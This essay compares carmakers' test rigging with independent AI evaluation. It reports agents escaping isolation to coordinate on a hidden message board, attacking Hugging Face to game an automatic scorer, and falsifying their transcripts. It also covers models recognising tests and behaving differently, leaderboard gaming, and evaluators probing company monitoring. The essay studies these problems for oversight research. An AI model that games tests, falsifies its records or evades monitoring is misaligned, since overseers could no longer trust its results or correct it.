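An insider first disclosed the test rigging at Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary that makes small cars. In April 2023 the company admitted that it had rigged side-collision tests, and it then appointed an outside committee. In December the committee reported 174 further irregularities in 25 categories of test, affecting 64 models and three engines, according to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023). Some dated back to 1989, and they became more common from 2014, according to Fortune (2023). Daihatsu halted sales of every model it had developed that was still in production.

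Daihatsu commissioned the committee, and the committee's report led to a halt in the company's sales, so whoever pays for an investigation does not always get the findings they want. Mitsubishi had also hired investigators, three former public prosecutors and a former Toyota director. They blamed poor governance that put pressure on engineers who lacked resources, according to Reuters' *Mitsubishi Motors report blames poor governance for mileage scandal* (2016).

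Several things probably kept these investigators honest. The companies had already confessed, so nobody would have believed a report that found no wrongdoing. Daihatsu had promised in advance to publish its committee's findings, according to The Sun Daily. The committee's chairman, a former president of the Tokyo District Court, had his own reputation to protect and did not need repeat business from Daihatsu. But these conditions existed only because someone had already exposed part of the fraud, and neither company had appointed such a committee during the decades when it could have prevented the scandal.

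The chairman, Makoto Kaiami, said that staff under pressure to deliver good results couldn't report problems to their superiors, according to CarSifu's *Toyota vows reform after affiliate Daihatsu caught in safety scandal*. Many employees must have known about at least some of the irregularities long before anyone who would act on them found out.

### Who usually detects fraud

Research on corporate fraud in general has found a similar pattern. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets (7%). Journalists and industry-specific regulators were also important.

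The researchers explain this pattern partly by access to information, which employees get by doing their jobs, and partly by incentives. Most employees have much more to lose than to gain by speaking up, but someone who reports fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money it recovers. This makes the most difference in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% elsewhere, so money seems to help.

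The study counts only frauds that someone detected. If employees are good at exposing some kinds of fraud but nobody is good at exposing others, those others are missing from the data. Most of the cases also concerned companies' finances, and a misstated account leaves different traces from a rigged crash test.

### How long the frauds lasted

The table compares the three carmakers. For Volkswagen it covers only the four-cylinder diesels in the EPA's first notice.

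| | Earliest known irregularity | Came to light | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Model year 2009 | 2014–15 | A university team measured the gap; regulators and an employee exposed the software |
| Mitsubishi | 1991 | 2016 | Nissan |
| Daihatsu | 1989 | 2023 | An insider, then the company's committee |

The fraud that outsiders helped expose was the shortest of the three, but three cases are too few to credit the outsiders. The starting dates for Mitsubishi and Daihatsu are also known only because investigators could search the companies' records. Each date marks the first irregularity anyone found, which may have been minor.

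Volkswagen's software still went unnoticed for about five years, although anyone could buy and test the cars. The West Virginia team finally measured the right pollutant on the right cars, but even they couldn't see the software, which its developers had known about from the beginning.

Daihatsu's irregularities would have been even harder for an outsider to detect. They included falsified test results, and the evidence was in the company's files. A tester who bought an affected car and crashed it might have found nothing wrong, because a car with falsified results may still perform well in a crash. Toyota knew of no accidents connected with the problem.

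## Who pays independent AI evaluators and what they can examine

Daihatsu could rig its tests for decades partly because it kept the evidence in its own files. Developers of advanced AI models also hold much of the information outsiders would like to have. Anyone can pay to use a released model, but only its developer has the records of how it trained the model, how the model behaved in internal tests and what happened when employees used it before release.

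Independent AI evaluators include METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California; Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers; and the AI Security Institute, a British government body. In the autumn of 2026, two of the leading developers, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes the GPT models), agreed to let outside evaluators work alongside their staff.

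### Donations and free tokens

METR is funded mainly by donations. It lists foundations, pooled charitable funds, individuals and the AI Security Institute among its supporters, and earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the most advanced ones. Its rule on employees used to be less strict. Barnes, METR's founder, once wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She gave this as an example of the conflicting incentives METR faced.

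METR accepts free tokens, the units in which developers measure and charge for the use of their models. One six-day investigation used about $400,000 worth. METR could probably have paid for these itself, since its *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But only a developer can let METR examine its unreleased models and internal records, so METR depends on developers more for access than for money.

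British taxpayers fund the AI Security Institute, so it too doesn't depend on developers' fees. It also supports METR financially and partners with it, so agreement between the two is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected evaluators would be.

A developer can still choose its evaluator even if the evaluator refuses fees. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI decide who carries out the reviews, which experts see as a threat to independence. New York's garages faced similar pressure because their customers could go elsewhere.

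### From a customer's access to internal documents

Evaluators don't need a company's invitation to test a model it already sells. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used public models to study how far AI could speed up AI research. Anyone with enough money could repeat that kind of work, but it can't cover models that a company uses internally and hasn't released.

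Developers sometimes give evaluators access to a model before release. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 this way, and published summaries of the tests in June and September 2026 respectively. It has also tested the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision). One METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's monitoring, and another spent three weeks on OpenAI's with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both companies' defences.

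In a third kind of work, evaluators check the developer's reasoning. Anthropic publishes risk reports that argue for conclusions about how dangerous its models are, and METR reviews some of these reports. For a pilot review in 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

These reviews can disagree with the company. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May METR (2026) published its view that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. METR depended on Anthropic for access and had used confidential material in the review, so this is fairly good evidence that it was willing to publish unwelcome findings.

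Developers have reason to worry about how evaluators handle their secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. Even so, METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

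### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. On 28 July METR published a proposal that companies systematically log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation, The Decoder reported. The next day METR reached an agreement with OpenAI to examine the Hugging Face break-in.

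The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but returned twice, spending six days there in all and finishing on 16 August. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI paid them nothing but gave them free use of its models. They used $400,000 worth, nearly six times what ICCT had paid for the whole West Virginia study.

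OpenAI set the period they could investigate, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement covered seven questions:

- which models took part;
- what instructions the agents had;
- what they did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned about it;
- whether they tried to conceal it;
- whether they worked together;
- whether the nature of the test contributed.

OpenAI had asked for the last one.

The investigators' main evidence was a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI first gave them about 285, found by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the sample was bound to overrepresent agents that joined the attack. After the investigators pointed out its limits, OpenAI provided a second set of 1,196, found by a simple search for agents that used a shared message board. Some transcripts were in both sets. In total, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts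 and 1.2 million entries from the board, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

### What the investigators found

The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to take part in the attack.

Many of the agents had been given tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets are like this. The agents therefore looked for a general method of getting the automatic scorer to pass them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and seemingly less to steal the answers. They also believed that the scorer would check their transcripts for how they had reached an answer, but OpenAI hadn't included that check.

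That belief led them to experiment with falsifying the transcripts. At least 96 transcripts showed clear signs of it:

96 ÷ 1,300 ≈ 7%

All the falsifications the team found were small tests. More skilful falsifications would have been harder to detect, so 7% is a lower bound. Other evaluators who rely on transcripts also need to know whether the model could have altered them.

The investigators checked how complete their evidence was by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had sent them. From this sample, they estimated that the agents in their dataset had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because many transcripts had small gaps, the team thought it had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

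### What they could not check

About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted, so the investigators couldn't run it again to see what would have made it behave differently. They also couldn't retrieve data from OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for each dataset. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign otherwise.

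The agreement also excluded several important subjects. According to OpenAI, its agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise the company's own systems after 13 July. The investigation did not cover either activity, or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal inquiry and its planned fixes.

In its proposal of 28 July, METR suggested asking whether an incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement with OpenAI left out all three questions. The report therefore explains what happened in one week of July much better than why the model was prone to behave that way.

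Most transcripts were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, although about 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of that model. Its mistakes included leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart and describing nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators also couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They mostly had to rely on spot checks, whereas the West Virginia team had been able to check its instruments against a government laboratory's.

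OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and the authors paraphrased others. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what the report notes.

They acknowledge that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this concern affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their findings. But an evaluator that takes no fee can still have a reason to soften its wording if it hopes to be invited back.

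The investigators also started work after the attack was public, much as Daihatsu's committee did after the company had confessed. They could explain an incident that OpenAI already had to answer for, and it is easier to get permission for that than for a search for unknown incidents.

### When the developer removes the evidence

METR had more time for its next large assessment, which asked whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, and METR also interviewed employees. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* gives the main result: Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. By METR's reckoning, the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in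 the two years from October 2023:

24 months ÷ 12 months = 2

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to give its broadest conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgment on evidence that METR itself found open to several interpretations.

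Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. His argument is plausible but also convenient for Anthropic, and outsiders can't weigh the commercial reason against the safety reason without seeing the redacted material.

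Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Investors may welcome rapid progress even if it alarms people worried about safety, so the headline finding wasn't clearly against the company's interest. METR's critical review in May is stronger evidence of independence.

Writing in her own name in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues against relying on private judgment. She says the science does not yet support talk of "auditing" and "verifying". While the West Virginia team could compare its cars' emissions with a legal limit, AI developers rarely make claims about risk that are precise enough to confirm or refute, and there is no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies do publish results on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but Cotra notes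 that the models may simply have been trained to do well on those benchmarks. If so, publishing evidence is more urgent than certifying it, because other researchers need it to work out what a good standard would be.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic voluntarily promised to embed independent evaluators, giving them desks and access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive this access. McCandlish has clarified that the assessment of Anthropic's research speed was separate and began earlier.

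Anthropic has given six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to what its own risk assessors have. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The METR employees still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

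Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may publicly dispute them as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. These terms are considerably better than those for the investigation at OpenAI, which let the company remove anything non-public. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open during the talks.

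METR is the only evaluator with these terms, which make up the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but, like METR, can publish without permission. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with the examiners whom bank regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison works for access but less well for authority. A bank can't decline its examiner or invite a different one, and the regulator can act on a bad report, whereas METR can only publish its findings.

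Anthropic's second partner, Accenture, is a consultancy that helps businesses and governments deploy AI. It will evaluate models through its AI subsidiary, Faculty. Anthropic expects that the two companies will each invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators that hold its shares or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but unlike METR, it sells AI services and so benefits when customers trust AI.

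### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase.

Apollo is to put six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims:

- training didn't reward models for subversion, which means covertly working against their developers' intentions;
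- demanding tests don't bring it out;
- models haven't attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them;
- the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models, including unreleased ones, and training data, test results, monitoring records and conversations with researchers. Four months of work by six people is roughly 500 person-days, compared with at most 18 for the Hugging Face investigation.

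Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redaction affects what it can conclude.

The rule on employees is more restrictive. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently. If one of them disclosed something as serious as the Volkswagen employee did, and OpenAI declined to attest to it, Apollo could report only that refusal unless it found other proof.

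In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge, because each team gets the access its assessment needs rather than the general access an employee has. The criticism seems right about the first phase, though OpenAI could still widen access later.

The table compares the terms of four of these projects.

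| | Team and time | What evaluators can examine | What the developer can withhold from publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, Hugging Face attack | 3 people, 6 days | Transcripts, messages, interviews | Any non-public information |
| METR on Anthropic's research speed | About 11 weeks of data | Internal data, interviews | Any non-public information |
| METR embedded at Anthropic | 6 people, from October 2026 | Internal tools and staff, with listed exceptions | Information in narrow, predefined categories |
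| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 people, 4 months | Selected models, data and records, researchers | Confidential information; staff remarks it won't attest to |

### What the companies have to do

OpenAI presents its programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed with four other companies on 29 September 2026. The signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) that the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A signatory that did nothing would face only embarrassment and possibly political pressure.

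By late November Anthropic had gone further than OpenAI in carrying out its promise, since METR's team had been in place for over a month. OpenAI had signed its contracts and published their outlines. Contracts can bind a developer during a project, but they don't oblige it to agree to another project. By contrast, a carmaker has to satisfy the EPA for every new model it wants to sell in the United States.

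The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed common rules under which developers would allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. If several evaluators insisted on such terms, a developer would find it harder to pick the most accommodating evaluator.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a way to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. Miles Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and his co-authors came from more than two dozen organisations. They define an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices, based on deep access to non-public information.

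They argue that most outside assessments fall well short of this because the assessors rely on public information and public products. An outsider can't tell exactly how the developer ran a test, whether the result applies more widely, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad news. Assessors who get more access usually work under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developer can influence the timing, the scope and what they publish.

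The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What an auditor does | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on the company's information and mainly assesses a particular system | The best current practice; proposed as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
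| AAL-3 | Takes fewer of the company's claims for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The Hugging Face investigation was far from AAL-4, since the investigators had to trust OpenAI's statement that the transcripts were unredacted. METR's embedded team at Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2, because it can examine how the company manages risk as well as individual models. So evaluation practice may have moved up a level at one company within a year.

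The top level would deal with false explanations like the ones Volkswagen gave regulators. Reaching it would require new technical methods as well as better contracts, so Brundage and colleagues want companies and governments to fund research on it.

They also point out that an audit can go out of date within days because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They recommend that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change. This is less necessary for crash ratings.

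Staff at METR, Apollo and Transluce co-wrote the paper, and all three organisations would get more work if developers had to undergo audits. OpenAI later chose all three for its programme. Their financial interest is a reason to be careful with the paper's recommendation of more auditing, but its description of current weaknesses matches METR's own disclosures about redactions and scope in its reports.

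### Paying for audits

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and want standard terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between a developer and an audit firm. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants of listed companies, could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation.

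How to pay independent evaluators is the least settled question. The paper calls for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and Anthropic acknowledged in September that there is no established system for funding independent evaluation. METR avoids fees by relying on donors, but donors can lose interest, and they may not want to pay indefinitely to check some of the world's richest companies.

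Developers could pay into a pooled fund that a separate body uses to hire evaluators. To match the arrangement that worked in Gujarat, that body would also have to assign an evaluator to each company and have some measurements repeated.

Repeating an AI evaluator's measurements would be harder than repeating measurements at a factory chimney. A second evaluator would need access to the same model and records, and the Hugging Face case shows that the developer may have restricted access to the model by then.

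### Insurers and uninvited testers

IIHS exists because car insurers pay for injuries. Insurers haven't taken on a similar role in AI on a comparable scale. METR names no insurer among its supporters, and in January 2026 insurers were awaiting decisions on requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. An insurer that doesn't cover a risk has little reason to pay for tests of it. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide on these requests quickly and to require AI companies that sell to the state to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Two of these researchers work at the AI Underwriting Company, so at least some people in the insurance business are interested in audits.

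People who test AI models without an invitation are in a weaker position than Consumer Reports was when it bought a car. The developer can close their accounts, and the model's safety filters may stop their work. Filters meant to block hacking stopped even the invited team at OpenAI from analyzing the attack until the company lifted them. An uninvited tester studying the same problem would probably have had to give up.

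Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend safe harbours, which are rules that protect people who test in good faith and follow accepted practice. Lawmakers could write these protections into law, or developers could promise them to researchers. The paper adds that someone must still be liable for any harm, since careless testing of an AI system for dangerous abilities can itself cause damage.

A safe harbour for testing might not cover what a tester later publishes. Suzuki sued over what Consumer Reports had published, although nobody disputed the magazine's right to drive the car.

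## Where the comparison between cars and AI holds and fails

Independent testers exposed gaming in cars, so independent evaluators should be able to expose it in AI systems. This argument rests on five premises about the evaluators:

- they can obtain the product as customers receive it;
- they can measure what matters outside the official test;
- they have a standard to compare the result with;
- someone can act on what they find;
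- they can survive publishing it.

Several authors have compared AI systems with Volkswagen's diesels. *AI Deception* (2023) discusses the diesels alongside simulated organisms that evolved to cheat a safety test. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, use the case to argue that evaluators should plan for systems that behave strategically. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, goes furthest and applies the legal term "defeat device" to AI. Outright rejections of the comparison are hard to find, but its supporters acknowledge some limits, chiefly that people wrote Volkswagen's software.

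### A rented car and a hosted model

A rented Jetta stays the same car throughout testing. But most outsiders can reach a closed AI model only through its developer's service, and the developer can change the model, or the instructions and filters around it, between runs. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that testers record the model version, the date and all the settings, so that nobody mistakes an unannounced update for a change in how the same model behaves. Outsiders also can't repeat a test once the developer withdraws the model.

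Ordinary products have begun to have the same problem. Kovařík and colleagues cite HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges in tests but rejected them months after a software update.

Evaluators can still protect themselves much as Consumer Reports does when it buys a car anonymously. Opening an ordinary account makes it harder for the developer to prepare a special model for them, and they can run thousands of tests for less than the price of a car. So the first premise holds fairly well for released models but fails for unreleased ones, such as the research model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

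The comparison holds best for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. An outsider can keep an unchanging copy and examine its internal workings, which is more than the West Virginia team could do with the Passat. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have found internal signals of evaluation awareness in one such model, Llama 3.3 70B, and that others have changed models' behaviour by altering signals of this kind. Outsiders can't examine or alter the internal workings of the closed models that many people use. A company that builds a product on an open model may modify it, so the downloaded copy isn't always what customers get.

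### The Llama 4 model that customers did not get

LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, is a public ranking of chatbots. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that users type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and that these votes determine each model's score. In April 2025 Meta submitted a model labelled "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental", which briefly ranked second. Meta released a different version of Llama 4 Maverick to the public.

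According to Ferrara, LMArena acknowledged the discrepancy within days. It said that Meta had interpreted LMArena's policy differently than expected. It also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and announced changes to its rules.

This is closer to a golden sample than to a defeat device, which is how Ferrara classes it. Neither version had to detect a test and change its behaviour, because Meta had given the ranking a different version from the one it released. Unlike a carmaker that secretly prepares a car for a magazine, Meta gave readers some warning by labelling its version "Experimental".

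*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a less visible problem. A few developers could test several versions privately on the ranking and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to Llama 4. Suppose that 27 versions were equally good and that chance alone spread their scores with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of them would, on average, score about 20 points too high:

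2.0 × 10 = 20 points

Here 2.0 is roughly how many standard deviations the highest of 27 random draws lies above the average.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also found that even limited extra data from the ranking could improve a model's results on a set of similar questions by up to 112%. A developer with that data could climb the ranking without making its model much better at anything else, which is close to designing a car for the test.

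### Whether a model can tell a test from real use

Volkswagen's software had to recognise one published driving cycle. The corresponding ability in AI is called evaluation awareness. Researchers measure it by showing a model records of conversations and asking which come from tests. They usually report the AUROC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

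In 2025 Needham and colleagues tried this on nine leading models with 1,000 records from 61 sources. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for records of agents at work, as Li and colleagues report. Li's team, which included two researchers from the AI Security Institute, tested 12 models in 2026 on 413 test records and 333 records of real use. It put up to five questions to the model about each record and took the share of answers that called it a test:

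score = answers of "test" ÷ number of questions

The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed developers did better than that developer's older ones.

Some of this may reflect the method. When six models judged real conversations the six had produced, which model wrote a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in scores. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations the most like real use. The wording of the questions also mattered, since a set chosen for one model lowered another's AUROC by up to 0.08. That is more than the difference between some generations of models, so small differences in these scores mean little.

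The closest AI equivalent of comparing a car's laboratory and road results comes from OpenAI, which has records of both tests and real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own records. The model labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests as evaluations, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations.

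The same researchers tried to build a test that looks like real use. They cut real conversations off after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of these simulated conversations as evaluations, almost the same share as for real ones.

The method also predicted some misconduct better than older tests did. Among categories of forbidden content whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold after a release, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's collection of difficult prompts got seven. Its worst error concerned GPT-5.4's habit of using a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2:

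35.2 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 21

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's records but can use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. With these older conversations, the method correctly identified the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So outsiders can measure chatbots under fairly realistic conditions, though less accurately than the developer can. Agents are harder to test realistically because they act on files and online services that an evaluator has to reconstruct.

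### Recognising a test and behaving differently

A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily game it. *Evaluation Faking* (2025) distinguishes between recognising a test, changing behaviour because of it, and the effect on the result. The studies by Needham and Li measured only recognition.

In one scenario OpenAI studied, its model o3 answered a survey privately and then had to give a safety board a copy of its answers. As training went on, o3 reasoned more about who might be checking, but its rate of misconduct ended up about where it had started.

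Other experiments have found that recognising a test does change a model's behaviour. One model's covert misconduct increased when OpenAI and Apollo Research suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and fell when they introduced such reasoning. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that at least part of the improvement from OpenAI's training against covert misconduct depended on the model recognising the test.

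Kovařík and colleagues show how much is at stake with a simple calculation. Suppose an AI system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and an unsafe one misbehaves at random in 1% of tasks. The chance that an unsafe system passes 1,000 tests is:

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

A clean record would then make the system more than 20,000 times as likely to be safe as unsafe. But if an unsafe system could always recognise a test and behave well in it, safe and unsafe systems would both pass every time, and the odds would stay even no matter how many tests the evaluator ran.

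### Behaviour that no engineer wrote

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the code that recognised the test, but in AI, similar behaviour can arise during training without anyone planning it. OpenAI followed o3 through part of its training on difficult tasks, before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which the model reasoned that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests.

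*AI Deception* describes a simpler example, in which researchers used a test to eliminate simulated organisms that reproduced too fast. The survivors reproduced slowly during the test and quickly the rest of the time. Nobody had designed them to do this, and they had no awareness of being tested.

Ferrara's definition of a defeat device covers both origins. It requires that something about the input distinguish tests from real use, that the system change its behaviour in response without anyone declaring it, and that the change improve the test result. A filter that openly refuses a dangerous request doesn't qualify. Ferrara lists 30 cases and says 19 of them arose in training. He chose the cases to fill a chart with at most two examples in each cell, so the numbers don't show which origin is more common. Some of the 19 are also open to dispute. In one experiment, researchers told the model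 how its training worked, and critics found that the results depended heavily on the wording.

The origin of the behaviour matters most for blame. Mr Justice Waksman could call Volkswagen's software a subversion of the test because people had built it for that purpose. The later English ruling requires an intention to treat the test differently, so a behaviour that nobody intended would probably be lawful under it. The American definition depends more on effects, but it covers elements of a car's design, and it isn't obvious that a learned habit is one. Ferrara leaves the question of liability open.

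A developer that discovers such a habit and sells the model without mentioning it has still chosen to conceal it. Betts's *The Machine That Knew When It Was Watched* contrasts Volkswagen's concealment with Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. Before releasing the model widely, Anthropic disclosed that in 7.6% of the test exchanges it examined, it had found internal signs that the model recognized the test.

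Detection also differs, because Contag and colleagues could look through engine software for stored distance curves, while a trained model contains no such curve. Anthropic has a method for translating a model's internal states into words. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that it found signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in a programming benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations whose users had agreed to share them. This shows that the model represented the situation differently, but doesn't establish that its behavior changed.

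Evaluators have one advantage over car testers, though it may not last, because many models write out their reasoning before they act. In a scenario about falsifying a log, the share of runs in which o3 reasoned about oversight and scoring fell from 54.9% to 2.7% by the time OpenAI released the model, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model now behaved well for good reasons or for other reasons it had stopped writing down.

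Regulators eventually had both Volkswagen's code and its confession as proof of cheating. An AI model can behave differently in tests without anyone having programmed it to, so there may be no one to confess. Evaluators therefore need experiments that change one condition at a time, as CARB did with its repeated cycle. One such experiment suppresses a model's reasoning about being tested, but it requires more access than most outsiders have.

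### Legal limits and developers' own thresholds

The West Virginia team could compare its measurements with a legal limit that applied to every carmaker. AI developers write and can revise their own safety frameworks, which set thresholds for when a model needs stronger safeguards. Li and colleagues cite version 3.1 of Anthropic's framework, which took effect in April 2026. These thresholds mostly describe what a model can do, not how often it is allowed to misbehave, so outsiders have no simple number to compare with their measurements. When Vishwarupe and colleagues tried to check OpenAI's results against a threshold, they found none in a usable form in the public report.

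But evaluators can find gaming without a legal limit. They can compare how often a model misbehaves in real use with the rate its developer published, as one can compare the Passat's road emissions with its laboratory result. This can show that the published rate is misleading, though not how much misconduct is acceptable. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their own measures and criteria instead of only checking the ones a company has picked.

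### Harms that are rare or have not happened yet

The Volkswagens emitted too much NOx on every one of the team's California routes, so a few days of driving were enough to find the problem. Some of the worst things an AI system might do are rare, and some have never happened. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, an evaluator needs about 3 ÷ p trials, where p is how often it occurs. For a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations:

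3 ÷ 0.00001 = 300,000 conversations

OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations for its study, so a developer can study samples of this size. Such samples are expensive for an outsider, and no number of ordinary conversations will show what a model would do in a situation that has not yet arisen.

In defence of the comparison, the harm from the diesels was also hard to see. Betts cites an estimate that the extra NOx from Volkswagen's American cars caused 59 early deaths between 2008 and 2015, but nobody could have identified the victims. The testers measured exhaust and relied on other research for its effect on health. AI evaluators can similarly measure lesser misconduct by models, such as deceiving users about what a tool did, but they lack comparable research on how well such misconduct predicts serious harm.

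### Who can act, and what they could demand

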